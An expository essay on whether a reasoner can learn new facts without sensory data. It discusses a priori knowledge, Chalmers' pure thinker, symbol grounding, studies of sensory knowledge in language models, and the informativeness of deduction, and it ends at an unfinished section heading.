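# Can a reasoner learn new facts without sensory data?

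## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether a reasoner can learn something new by thinking alone or always needs input from the world. The question belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies the nature, sources and limits of knowledge. It now also matters in practice, because engineers build AI systems that reason at length and train on text the systems generated themselves, and people disagree about how much such systems can learn without new data.

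The question cannot be answered yes or no until we specify the reasoner and the kind of fact it is meant to learn.

### Three situations, two kinds of fact

"Without sensory data" can describe a mind that has never had any input. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) uses "pure thinker" for a being that can think but has never been able to sense and lacks even sensory imagery.

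The phrase can also describe a cut-off reasoner, which gathered data in the past but receives no more. An astronomer in a windowless room with ten years of her own notebooks cannot take another measurement, but she may still find a pattern in them that she missed. Chalmers distinguishes this case from the pure thinker. He attacks the thesis that thinking requires *having had* the capacity to sense, and a being that lost its senses but went on thinking would be consistent with that thesis. He finds this version in Aquinas and Hume. Aristotle's remark that the soul never thinks without an image suggests a stricter version, in which a thinker needs senses or imagery at the time of the thought.

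In the remaining situation, the reasoner still receives inputs, but they are misleading. The standard example is a brain in a vat, whose inputs all come from a computer that simulates an ordinary world. In the seventeenth century, Descartes imagined a deceiving demon instead. This reasoner has as much data as anyone, but the data may not be about what it thinks they are about.

An answer for one of these reasoners may not hold for another. For example, an argument that a pure thinker could never learn the colour of grass does not apply to the astronomer, who may have written it down.

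The question also covers two kinds of fact. A logical fact is a truth of logic or mathematics, fixed by the axioms and definitions, such as the fact that there is no largest prime number. A contingent fact is one that could have been otherwise, such as the electron's mass of about 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms. The Scottish philosopher David Hume drew much the same distinction in the eighteenth century, between "relations of ideas" and "matters of fact". He wrote that the truths Euclid demonstrated would stay certain even if nature contained no circle or triangle. Denying a matter of fact, however, never implies a contradiction. A universe with heavier electrons is conceivable, so physicists had to measure the electron's mass.

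The two kinds can look alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* pairs the arithmetical claim "2 + 2 = 4" with the claim that two quarts of any liquid added to two more quarts make four quarts. The claim about liquids belongs to chemistry, and it is false because two quarts of water and two quarts of carbon tetrachloride do not combine to make four quarts.

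A "new" fact, in either case, is one that is new to the reasoner. There was no largest prime before anyone proved it.

### Knowledge and its grounds

On the textbook analysis of knowledge, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. The last condition is meant to exclude luck. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), William tosses a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but he did not know that it would.

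A justified true belief may still not be knowledge. Gettier (1963) showed this in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* with the example of a job applicant named Smith. Smith has strong evidence that his rival Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is justified, but it is true only by accident. Philosophers have proposed many repairs to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but none has won wide acceptance.

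Philosophers also disagree about what justification is. Internalists think it depends wholly on states inside the reasoner, such as the evidence she can bring to mind. Reliabilists think it depends on whether the process that formed the belief tends to produce true beliefs. Their view makes it easier to say that an animal or machine knows something even if it cannot give its reasons.

Justification is *a priori* if it is independent of experience, and *a posteriori* if it rests on experience. A priori justification can still depend on experience for the concepts involved, but not for the evidence. Someone who had never seen colours could not fully understand the claim that nothing is red all over and green all over at the same time, but a person who does understand it can see that it is true without surveying objects. A priori justification is also fallible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's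 *A Priori and A Posteriori* describes a taxpayer who adds up some figures in his head, gets a different total from a calculator, and rightly gives up his own. His original justification was a priori even though experience defeated it.

Two other distinctions are closely related to this one. A statement is *analytic* if it is true by the meanings of its words, like "all bachelors are unmarried", and *synthetic* if its truth depends on more than that, like the statement that the sun is about 93 million miles away. A truth is *necessary* if it holds in every possible world, and otherwise *contingent*. Saul Kripke argued in 1972 that a priori, analytic and necessary do not always go together, though many philosophers had assumed they did. On his account, water is H₂O in every possible world, though chemists had to discover it. There are also proposed examples of contingent truths that can be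 known a priori. "I am here now" is contingent, since the speaker might have been elsewhere or never born, yet she can know it whatever her experiences are. Philosophers still dispute these cases. The contingent a priori examples mostly depend on how words such as "I", "here" or "metre" get their reference, and are very different from facts such as the mass of the electron.

### Ways of inferring

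Deduction is inference in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, three is prime and greater than two, so there is a prime greater than two.

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, and it doesn't guarantee that its conclusions are true. Peter Achinstein gave a typical inductive rule in the same issue of *Analysis* as Gettier's paper: if most As examined under a wide variety of conditions have been B, conclude that the next A will probably be B. Hume made famous the problem of whether anything justifies such a rule.

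Abduction is inference to the hypothesis that would best explain what is known. A man who wakes to find the street, the roofs and the parked cars all wet concludes that it rained in the night. Neither the premises nor any count of past cases guarantees this conclusion, since a street cleaner could have wet all three, but rain explains the most and requires the fewest unlikely assumptions.

For a reasoner who holds beliefs in degrees, Bayes' rule states how evidence should change them:

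P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis and E is the *evidence*, what the reasoner has just learned. P(H) is the *prior*, the probability she gave H before she learned E. P(E | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of E if H is true. P(E) is the overall probability of E, averaged across H and its rivals, weighted by their priors. The left-hand side is her new probability for H.

Suppose she gives a 1% chance that a coin has two heads, and otherwise takes it to be fair. She tosses it five times and gets five heads. A two-headed coin is certain to give that result, while a fair coin has a 1 in 32 chance of giving it, so the rule raises her probability that the coin has two heads from 1% to about 24%. If she had never tossed the coin, the rule would have given her no reason to change that probability. It would also have stayed at 1%, however many times she tossed the coin, if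 both hypotheses had made the results equally probable. Anyone who tries to tell from her own experiences whether she is a brain in a vat has this problem.

### Rationalists, empiricists and Kant

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Continental Rationalism* quotes Francis Bacon comparing empiricists to ants, which gather material and use it, and rationalists to spiders, which spin webs out of themselves. Bacon preferred the bee, which takes material from flowers and digests it. Few philosophers fit neatly under the label "empiricist" or "rationalist".

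Rationalists begin with knowledge that experience seems unable to supply. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates uses questions and illustrations to lead a slave to a piece of mathematics he didn't know, and Plato explains that the slave's soul knew it before birth and has now recollected it. Descartes held that only two acts of the intellect give knowledge without fear of error: intuition, which grasps a truth directly, and deduction from truths known by intuition. He claimed to establish through them that God exists and that mind and body are distinct substances. Leibniz argued that the senses show only particular instances, and that no number of instances can show that something *must* be so. Since arithmetic and geometry consist of truths that must be so, he concluded that their proof cannot depend on the senses, even if nobody would have thought of them without the senses.

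Empiricists answer that experience is the only source of ideas. Locke compared the mind to a blank slate that experience fills through sensation and through reflection, which is the mind's awareness of its own operations. Hume held that every simple idea copies an earlier impression, and if a philosophical term seemed meaningless, he advised asking which impression it came from. As the one exception, he allowed that a man who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade. Neither philosopher denied that proof gives knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004) explains that most empiricists accept intuition and deduction for relations among ideas, but disagree with rationalists about whether reason alone can establish substantive truths about the external world.

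Immanuel Kant drew on both sides. In the opening of Lumen Learning's text of *The Critique of Pure Reason*, he wrote that all knowledge begins with experience, but that it does not follow that all of it arises out of experience. He claimed that some a priori knowledge is synthetic, and so informative. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge, A Priori* gives two of his examples. One is "7 + 5 = 12", where he thought the concept of twelve is not contained in that of seven plus five. The other is that the straight line between two points is the shortest. Many later empiricists rejected the claim that a priori knowledge can be synthetic. Bonjour (2005), in *A priori knowledge and justification, recent work on*, distinguishes moderate empiricists, who allow a priori justification only for matters of definition or meaning, from radical ones, who follow W. V. Quine in denying that a priori justification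 exists.

### What counts as sensory data

All these positions depend on the word "experience", but there is no agreement on what it covers. Chalmers finds three elements in the idea of sensing: input from outside, a rich sort of conscious experience, and a picture-like form of mental representation. Ordinary sight has all three, but unconscious perception lacks the conscious experience and a digital sensor lacks the picture-like format. For his argument, Chalmers counts anything with at least one of these elements as sensing.

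Text counts as sensory data on that generous definition. A large language model, an AI system that takes in and produces text, therefore has a kind of sense, unless sensing requires conscious experience. Text also carries traces of what other people perceived. Chalmers points out that the written name "Obama" has a causal history that leads back partly to the man. So a system that has read a great deal and is then shut off from the world may never have seen anything, but it is more like the astronomer with her notebooks than a pure thinker, although other people wrote the records it relies on.

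Definitions of the a priori differ on whether awareness of one's own thoughts counts as experience. Some, such as the one in *A priori* (Moser, 2011), contrast the a priori only with evidence from the senses. Taken strictly, such a definition makes a person's knowledge that she is now thinking about prime numbers a priori, even though that fact is contingent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on a priori justification also objects that definitions listing the five human senses would make what a bat learns by echolocation a priori. The broader usage counts introspection as experience, along with memory and testimony. The choice matters for a mind without senses because, if introspection is not a sense, such a mind can learn contingent facts without sensory data, beginning with facts about itself.

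Philosophers disagree about the output of a computer program for another reason. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to 1,834 graphs (networks of points and lines) and had a supercomputer check each one, which took over a month and produced a proof too long for anyone to read. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) recounts Thomas Tymoczko's argument that belief in the theorem rested on the premise that carefully written programs reliably output truths. He concluded that because this premise is a claim about equipment, the knowledge was empirical and running the program was an experiment.

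Tyler Burge disagreed, and compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who recalls that she proved a lemma this morning may rely on her memory unless she has reason to distrust it. The reasoning she remembers supports her next step, and she isn't performing an experiment on her brain. Appel and Haken's program took the same steps they would have taken by hand, so Burge thought it extended their reasoning, whereas a thermometer adds information that no reasoning contains. Engineers must test a computer before anyone can use it this way, but on Burge's view those tests are not part of the grounds for the theorem.

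Duede and Davey agree with Burge only when people understand what the program is doing at each step. Nobody understands a trained neural network in that way. Suppose a network that had never misclassified a graph reported that all 1,834 pass. Its track record would give users strong inductive grounds for the theorem, but no a priori ones. If the network also wrote out a formal proof, a transparent proof-checking program could supply the a priori grounds, even if the proof were too long for any human to read.

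## What a mind that has never had senses could think and know

In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) described a man whom God creates all at once, fully formed and floating in the air or in a void. The man cannot see anything outside himself, no current of air presses on his skin, and his limbs are spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna held that this "floating man" would affirm without doubt that he exists, but would affirm nothing about his hands, heart, brain or the outside world.

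Adamson and Benevich (2018) argue in *The Thought Experimental Method* that Avicenna had the fairly narrow aim of finding out whether a connection to a body is part of the soul's essence. We can understand what a triangle is without thinking of its sides as equal, so equal sides are not part of its essence. In the same way, if the floating man can grasp that he exists without grasping that he has a body, a body is not part of his soul's essence. Critics reply that a person can know that Cicero exists without knowing that Tully does, even though they are the same man. The floating man's soul might likewise be his brain without his realising it.

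That objection does not affect the claim relevant here, that the man thinks about himself while sensing nothing. However, Avicenna doesn't argue for this claim in the passage. He expects a perceptive reader to see that it is true.

The floating man is also not quite a pure thinker. Chalmers points out that he still has the capacity to see and to feel his limbs, although he has no chance to use it. He may also sense the position of his body, or have mental images. So the example suggests at most that thinking doesn't require *using* the senses. An empiricist could still say that the man's unused visual and bodily systems make his thoughts possible.

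### Whether a pure thinker is possible

The thesis that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense is false if even one pure thinker, a being that thinks without ever having had that capacity, is possible. Chalmers grants that probably no human has ever been one. Helen Keller, who is sometimes mentioned as an example, had touch, taste and smell, and was not born deaf or blind. A human born with no working senses at all, including the bodily ones, would very likely never develop the ability to think, but the thesis covers every possible thinker, not just humans. Even Aristotle and Aquinas accepted it only for humans, since they held that angels think without senses.

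Chalmers's argument has three steps:

1. We can conceive of an AI system with no inputs, outputs or imagery that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.
2. If something seems conceivable, it is possible unless there is a *defeater*, meaning a reason to think that we have not really conceived of it or that it is impossible all the same.
3. There is no convincing defeater in this case.

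The second step needs care because things can have hidden natures. If Kripke was right about water, anyone who imagines water made of something other than H₂O is imagining something impossible. Thinking might also have a hidden nature that involves sensing. The AI system would then be doing something that only resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that anything that meets all the conditions in our concept of thinking is thinking, even if it works differently from a human brain. If he is wrong about the word, he says, a system that schminks would still be on a par with a human who thinks.

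Chalmers finds the other candidate defeaters plausible for some thoughts but not for all. Strong externalism, for example, holds that every thought depends partly on the thinker's relations to its environment. Hilary Putnam made a good case that thinking about water requires some connection to water, but this does not show that a being that adds two and two needs a connection to anything. Strong embodiment holds that all thinking consists partly of bodily processes, which is easier to believe of thoughts about dancing than of thoughts about addition. Chalmers calls his arguments quick and far from conclusive. They rely heavily on arithmetic, where the intuition that senses are unnecessary is strongest.

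### The case for needing senses

Strong concept empiricism challenges even the arithmetical example. Its best-known recent defenders, Lawrence Barsalou and Jesse Prinz, hold that all human concepts have a sensory basis, including abstract and mathematical ones. They oppose an older view in cognitive science that concepts are *amodal* symbols, which belong to no particular sense and work rather like words in an inner language.

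The empiricist view of abstract concepts is more plausible than it may sound. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives the example of art, which a person might understand through a colourful painting, a feeling of awe and a favourite concert. It also cites evidence that action words engage the parts of the brain that control movement. If even "justice" and "theory" get their meaning from a combination of such experiences, perhaps "two" gets its meaning from seeing pairs of things.

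But evidence about action words doesn't show that numbers work the same way. Chalmers thinks the research favours amodal representation in mathematics, with sensory representation important elsewhere. The evidence is also about humans, and Barsalou himself allows that an AI system might have amodal concepts.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a more general difficulty, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, not only to the people who interpret its output. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads to more symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes this loop as a symbolic merry-go-round.

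*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network in which definitions link words to other words. A learner who already understands some of the words can work out others from their definitions. But nobody can learn the whole dictionary from definitions alone, because the definitions are circular, so some words must get their meaning from elsewhere.

Harnad proposed that the senses give symbols their meaning. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, he thought that the mind forms sensory copies of things and then reduces them to the features that identify a category. These representations ground a set of basic symbols, which the mind combines to form the rest. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn what a zebra is from a description.

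The dictionary argument shows that definitions alone are not enough to give words meaning, but it doesn't show that the senses must supply the rest. The 2008 paper lists innate grounding as an alternative to sensorimotor learning. For "two", it might also be enough that the thinker uses the symbol to count, add and prove theorems, which no dictionary does. It is hard to see how anything similar could work for "red" or "water".

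### Which concepts it could have

Chalmers's own survey of concepts divides them in roughly this way.

| Concept | Could a pure thinker have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two, plus, and, exist | Yes | Their content plausibly comes from their role in reasoning |
| Cause, law, chance, object, part | Yes | No sense seems essential to having them |
| I, think, judge | Yes | They seem to require neither senses nor links to the environment |
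| Time | Arguably | It could notice its thoughts following one another |
| Space | In part | It could grasp the mathematics of space, but not how space appears in perception |
| Red, painful, loud | In part | Full understanding takes the experience |
| Walking, singing | In part | Full understanding takes perception of a body and its actions |
| Water | By description only | The ordinary concept requires a connection to water |
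| Barack Obama | By description only | The ordinary concept requires a connection to the man |
| This, that | Only for its own thoughts | It perceives nothing else that it could pick out |

The entry for red relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has learned all the physical facts about colour while living in a black and white room. She can use the word "red" correctly and knows how red relates to the other colours. But when she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to gain the full concept, which she previously had only in part. A pure thinker would be in Mary's position for every sensory quality, and worse off because it would have no books from which to learn the physical facts.

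Chalmers concludes that a pure thinker would be largely a "structuralist" about everything outside its own mind. It could think that certain quantities exist and obey certain laws, without knowing what any of them is like. For example, it could consider the hypothesis that there are two kinds of particle, one of which resists acceleration about 1,836 times as strongly as the other. This is true of protons and electrons, but the thinker would have no more reason to believe it than to believe the same hypothesis with a different number.

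### What introspection adds

A pure thinker could learn mathematical facts by proof, but it would need introspection to know what it had been thinking about. Chalmers holds that even the first step of "I think, therefore I am" plausibly depends on introspection for its justification, although a being might be able to think "I think" without introspecting.

Introspection would also supply the thinker with data. Suppose it notices that it makes more mistakes in long proofs than in short ones, and that most of these mistakes involve a result it established many steps earlier. It could infer by abduction that its memory has a limited capacity, and test this by attempting more proofs of different lengths. Chalmers thinks a pure thinker might develop a small empirical science of its own thoughts in this way. It could also form hypotheses about what causes its thoughts, and might even be justified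 in believing some of these hypotheses.

The thinker's discovery about long proofs counts as experience in Laurence BonJour's broad sense. According to a passage quoted in Turri's *Contingent A Priori Knowledge*, BonJour counts a process as experience if it is a causal response to particular features of the world and produces beliefs about features that could have been otherwise. The thinker's past mistakes helped cause its belief about them, and it might have made different mistakes or none. It can also get the facts wrong, for instance by misremembering which proofs failed, much as an astronomer can misread her notebook. BonJour accordingly groups introspection with the senses as a source of empirical justification.

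"I am thinking" is a harder case, and Turri notes that philosophers disagree about whether it is empirical. An ordinary observation can go wrong because the observation and the thing observed are separate, as when a thermometer reads 20 degrees in a 15-degree room. But a being that judges "I am thinking" cannot be mistaken, because judging is a kind of thinking.

Timothy Williamson used a similar idea to argue that a thinker can know a contingent truth a priori. Ruffino (2016), in *Superficially and Deeply Contingent A Priori Truths*, describes Williamson's rule that it is safe to believe P if P follows logically from the premise that someone believes P. The rule covers "There is at least one believer", since believing it makes it true, but not "Most of my mistakes come in long proofs", which a thinker can believe when it is false. So nearly everything that a mind without senses could learn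 about its own thinking would rest on something very like observation.

### Contingent truths that need no observation

Williamson's example is one of the few contingent truths that a thinker can apparently know a priori. The most famous is Kripke's. Suppose someone introduces "metre" as the name for the length of a certain metal bar at a certain moment. That person can know, without measuring anything, that the bar is one metre long at that moment. The statement is still contingent, because the bar could have been hotter then, and so slightly longer. It would have been more than a metre long in that case, since "metre" names the length the bar actually had.

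Turri thinks this example conflates two truths. One is that any bar used in the standard way to define a unit is one unit long at that moment, which is a priori but also necessary. The other is that this particular bar is one metre long, which is contingent, but a person can know it only by learning through her senses that someone is using *this* bar to define the metre.

Gareth Evans accepted that there are truths of this kind but argued that they are harmless. He introduced the name "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. Anyone who understands the name can know that if one person invented the zip, Julius did. This is contingent in one sense, because the person who in fact invented the zip might have become a baker instead. But we learn nothing from it about who that person was. If Kant turned out to have invented the zip, "Julius" would have been a name for Kant all along, and the sentence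 would still be true.

Evans called truths like this *superficially* contingent. A truth is *deeply* contingent if understanding the sentence that states it does not by itself guarantee that some fact makes it true. For example, it is deeply contingent that the electron has the mass it does. Evans thought it would be intolerable if anyone could know such a truth a priori.

The line between deep and superficial contingency is hard to draw. In *On the Deeply Contingent A Priori*, Chalmers considers a definition based on the logic of the word "actually". It handles "Julius" well, but it makes "I am here now" deeply contingent even though that sentence is a priori, which he takes as a sign that the definition is too narrow. He prefers to ask whether a sentence would be true whichever possible world turned out to be the actual one. "I am here now" passes that test, and arguably so does every other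 a priori truth, in which case no deeply contingent truth could be known a priori. Ruffino has doubts about the whole distinction, partly because it requires Evans to make a controversial separation between what a sentence conveys to a thinker and the proposition it expresses.

John Hawthorne asked whether a thinker could know something deeply contingent without any experience. As Turri describes his example, a disembodied being called the Explainer has not yet had any sensory experience. It works through the courses its experience might take and asks which theory of physics would best explain each. It concludes that theory T would best explain one such course, L, and infers that if it undergoes L, then T is true. This conditional could be false, since the best explanation is not always the right one, and no stipulation about what a name refers to guarantees its truth. Hawthorne finds it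 plausible that if the conditional is true, the Explainer knows it.

Turri objects that the best explanation may still be improbable. Suppose T has a 30% chance of being the right explanation of L, and seven rival theories have a 10% chance each. T is the best of the eight, but it is probably wrong. If it is right, the Explainer has been lucky, like Smith with the ten coins in his pocket. Hawthorne's example therefore needs cases in which, before any data come in, one theory is far more probable than all its rivals together. A pure thinker would also have only part of the concept it needs to describe a course of experience that includes seeing red, so it could run the Explainer's exercise only on the structure of possible experiences.

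Turri has a different candidate for contingent a priori knowledge. He imagines Sam, who considers the single most unlikely event that could happen at this instant. In the refined version, she believes that if there is a unique event like this, and its probability is at most one in a quintillion, then it is not happening. She could be wrong, so the belief is contingent, and no observation seems to support it. Some philosophers deny that long odds alone can give knowledge. Turri replies that we learn last night's score from a newspaper even though we know newspapers occasionally misprint scores. Even if he is right, Sam doesn't know which event she has ruled out. She could not use her knowledge to work out the mass of an electron, or even whether electrons exist.

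### Thinkers whose only input is text

A language model trained only on text has far more information than a pure thinker. But *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on form, meaning the words without the things they are about, has no way to learn meaning. This is close to Harnad's dictionary problem, but with much more text than a dictionary contains.

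Chalmers replies by imagining a "pure thinker/talker", a pure thinker that can also receive and produce language through a digital channel. If someone tells it "I am conscious", it knows at least that it has received those words. With enough input, it can find patterns and use abduction to form theories about the world that produces them. It can also learn history and science from testimony, as people do from books. Because speakers' use of "water" is causally linked to water, the thinker/talker can use the word to think about water itself, not just whatever fits some description. It would still have only Mary's partial concept of red. Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses would not prevent existing language models from thinking or understanding, not that they actually do so.

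*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) is less generous. It argues that language models have no connection to the world themselves but exploit the one that human writers have already put into the text, and that this works only for subjects on which the training text is consistent, accurate and plentiful enough. Chalmers would describe this as an indirect kind of grounding. The two accounts disagree about whether a model *understands* what it reads, but both imply that a model should do worst on things that people rarely put into words.

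Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared ratings of about 4,442 words by people and by four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. Seven of the rating scales, such as how pleasant or how concrete a thing is, did not concern particular senses or movements. Six concerned the senses, and five concerned actions with different parts of the body.

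For each model and scale, Xu and colleagues checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, but only 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. The two text-only models accounted for six of the 16 and none of those on the sensory or movement scales. To explain the poor results on movement, the researchers suggest that people may describe their movements less often than what they see and hear, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having moved.

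These ratings test knowledge *about* sensory experience. The researchers first asked how much the models themselves experienced something by smelling it, but the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked about human beings instead. Mary could in principle answer such questions perfectly without leaving her room. The poor scores therefore show that the models had not learned some facts about human experience that words could have conveyed. They don't show whether a model that scored perfectly would fully grasp what red is.

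Text seems to convey a good deal of structure. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes earlier work in which the arrangement of colour words inside language models matched how people perceive the colours. Blind people provide only a partial comparison, because they have touch and hearing, which a text-only model lacks. According to *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), people born blind can learn some facts about shape, texture and size from descriptions and inference, but blind participants in one study had trouble sorting animals by colour.

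It is less clear how much adding images helps. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on the scales most closely related to vision, but the two models also differed in other ways. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. In the 2025 study of embodied knowledge, models with vision did no better than the corresponding text-only models at telling sensory contrasts apart, and all of them scored between 50% and 70%.

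Xu and colleagues mainly tested four models from 2023, and newer models' ratings match people's more closely. Chlapanis and colleagues had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, taste, movement and emotion. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The estimated correlation between groups of people was 0.89. Larger models generally did better.

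The same models did much worse when the researchers gave them abstract words and asked for whatever properties came to mind. No model's answers correlated with people's above 0.37, while the correlation between groups of people was above 0.9, and larger models did not reliably do better. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. Some of the models had learned from images as well as text, so a lack of visual input cannot fully explain the results. Ignorance of which words people connect with emotion cannot fully explain them either, since the models rated that fairly well when asked directly.

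## How deduction can give a reasoner knowledge it did not have

A pure thinker could prove that there are infinitely many primes, but according to an old argument, it would learn nothing by doing so. D'Agostino (2014), in *Analytic Inference and the Informational Meaning of the Logical Operators*, quotes a version by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. In this version, an inference is invalid if its premises don't contain its conclusion, and useless if they do, because the conclusion is then nothing new. So no inference can be both valid and useful.

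In 1973, the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka used the name "the scandal of deduction" for the problem of saying in what sense logic and mathematics give us new information. He thought it obvious that they do in some sense, since they would otherwise have no point.

### Why every tautology carries zero information

The puzzle is especially sharp in a theory that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap published in 1953. They measured the information in a statement by how much it rules out:

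INF(P) = −log₂ Pr(P)

A statement P carries −log₂ Pr(P) bits of information, where Pr(P) is the probability of P before any evidence. For a fair die, "it landed on four" has a probability of 1/6 and carries about 2.6 bits, while "it landed on an even number" has a probability of 1/2 and carries one bit. "It landed on a number from one to six" carries zero bits because it rules out nothing.

A tautology, such as "it is raining or it isn't", is true in every possible situation. Its probability is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so it carries no information. *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) explains why this affects all deduction. A conclusion Q follows from some premises exactly when "if the premises are true, then Q" is a tautology. Q then rules out only possibilities that the premises already rule out. For example, "the number is even" follows from "the number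 is four" but is less informative. If the axioms of arithmetic hold in every possible world, an arithmetical theorem that took centuries to prove also has probability 1 and carries no information.

The theory identifies a real limit on deduction. If every premise is a logical fact, the premises rule out no possible world, and neither does anything that follows from them. For example, the mass of the electron cannot be deduced from the axioms of arithmetic. Deduction can reach a contingent fact only if at least one premise is contingent. The scandal concerns logical facts and the consequences of contingent premises that the reasoner has not noticed.

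### Hempel's answer and Hintikka's

Carl Hempel argued in 1945 that the novelty of a deduced conclusion is only psychological. On his view, Pythagoras' theorem adds nothing objectively new to the postulates of geometry, and a proof makes us aware of what we committed ourselves to when we accepted them.

Michael Dummett objected to this kind of answer because he thought philosophers were so anxious to justify deduction that they made it pointless. They claimed that whoever recognises the premises as true has thereby recognised the conclusion as true. Anyone who accepted the axioms of a theory would then know all its theorems, and mathematicians would only have to write them down. Hempel could reply that he allowed for people being unaware of the consequences, but his word "psychological" implies that the problem is a human weakness and that a better mind would see the consequences at once.

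In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is a logical truth. This makes it hard to believe that deduction never gives a reasoner new information. Hintikka concluded that Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure of information was of little use on its own, because no general method could calculate how much information a person had.

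Hintikka distinguished two measures of information. *Depth information*, which is essentially Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure, is not computable in general, and deduction never increases it. *Surface information* is computable, and deduction can increase it when an argument brings in new individuals. For example, to prove that there are infinitely many primes, Euclid took any finite list of primes, multiplied them together and added one, which brought in a number not on the list. Hintikka saw such steps as examples of what Kant called synthetic a priori reasoning.

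Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson argued in 2008 that the proposal fails because it covers too little. It applies only to some deductions about relations between things, and not to deductions that involve only simple properties or to propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" applied to whole sentences.

Hintikka accepted that propositional logic was uninformative, because a mechanical procedure can check any inference in it. A truth table lists every combination of true and false for the simple sentences in an argument, and shows whether the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. But each additional simple sentence doubles the number of rows. An argument with 100 simple sentences needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, and a computer that checked a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years to check them all.

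Other methods are often faster than a truth table, but Stephen Cook's 1971 work implies that a method that was fast for every propositional argument would also give fast methods for a large class of other hard problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. D'Agostino and Floridi take this conjecture as a reason to doubt that propositional logic is trivial. If nobody can extract the information in practice, there is little point in saying that the reasoner already had it.

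### Assumptions that the premises do not contain

D'Agostino proposes that a person holds the information that a sentence is true only if she can tell, in practice and not just in principle, that she holds it. She can hold the information that "the passenger took the nine o'clock train or the ten o'clock train" is true without holding the information that either part is true.

Some inferences use only information the reasoner already holds. From "P or Q" and "not P", she can infer Q. From "if P then R" and P, she can infer R. D'Agostino and Floridi collect rules of this kind into a system and prove that a computer can decide whether a conclusion follows by these rules in time that grows at most with the square of the problem's size. They say these inferences add no information.

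Other inferences need more. Take the premises "P or Q", "if P then R" and "if Q then R", from which R follows. The rules don't lead to it. She could use "P or Q" if she knew that one half was false, and "if P then R" if she knew that P was true or that R was false, but she knows none of these things. She can get to R by splitting the problem into two cases:

1. Suppose that P is true. Then "if P then R" gives R.
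2. Suppose instead that P is false. Then "P or Q" gives Q, and "if Q then R" gives R.
3. P is either true or false, so R is true.

In each case the reasoner adds something that the premises do not contain, uses it, and then drops it. D'Agostino and Floridi call such assumptions *virtual information*, after the virtual particles of physics, which appear and vanish. They compare the process to a problem in geometry. Two flat triangles may be mirror images that nobody can line up by sliding them across the page. Lifting one off the page and turning it over solves the problem, but a creature that lived in the page would have to reason about a space outside its world to reach this conclusion about the page.

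A proof can also make one assumption inside another. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal were each either in or out last night, which gives eight possibilities, and that eight premises each rule out a different one. The premises can't all be true, because they leave no possibility open. To show this, the reasoner can suppose that Ann was in and then, within that case, that Bob was in too. One premise now implies that Cal was out, and another implies that he was in. The reasoner then has to find the same contradiction in the other three cases, where Ann, Bob or both were out.

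D'Agostino and Floridi measure an inference's depth by how much nesting it needs. For any fixed limit on depth, a computer can find what follows in a feasible time, but that time grows as the limit rises. With no limit, the system yields all of classical propositional logic. D'Agostino suggests that depth may also reflect the mental effort people need to see that an inference is valid.

This answer is better than Hempel's because it makes novelty objective. If an inference needs three nested assumptions, a reasoner that can manage only two cannot reach its conclusion, whatever the reasoner's psychology. The answer also reveals an ambiguity in Cohen and Nagel's argument. Validity requires only that the premises contain the conclusion in the sense that they cannot be true without it. It doesn't follow that anyone who holds the premises also holds the conclusion.

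But depth cannot be the only thing that makes a deduction informative. Suppose a reasoner is given A and ten thousand premises in random order, of the form "if A then B", "if B then C" and so on. Each step is trivial and none needs an assumption, so on this account the final conclusion is not new information. Yet a reasoner who spent many hours working through the premises by hand would still learn something.

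### Learning that 2,021 is not prime

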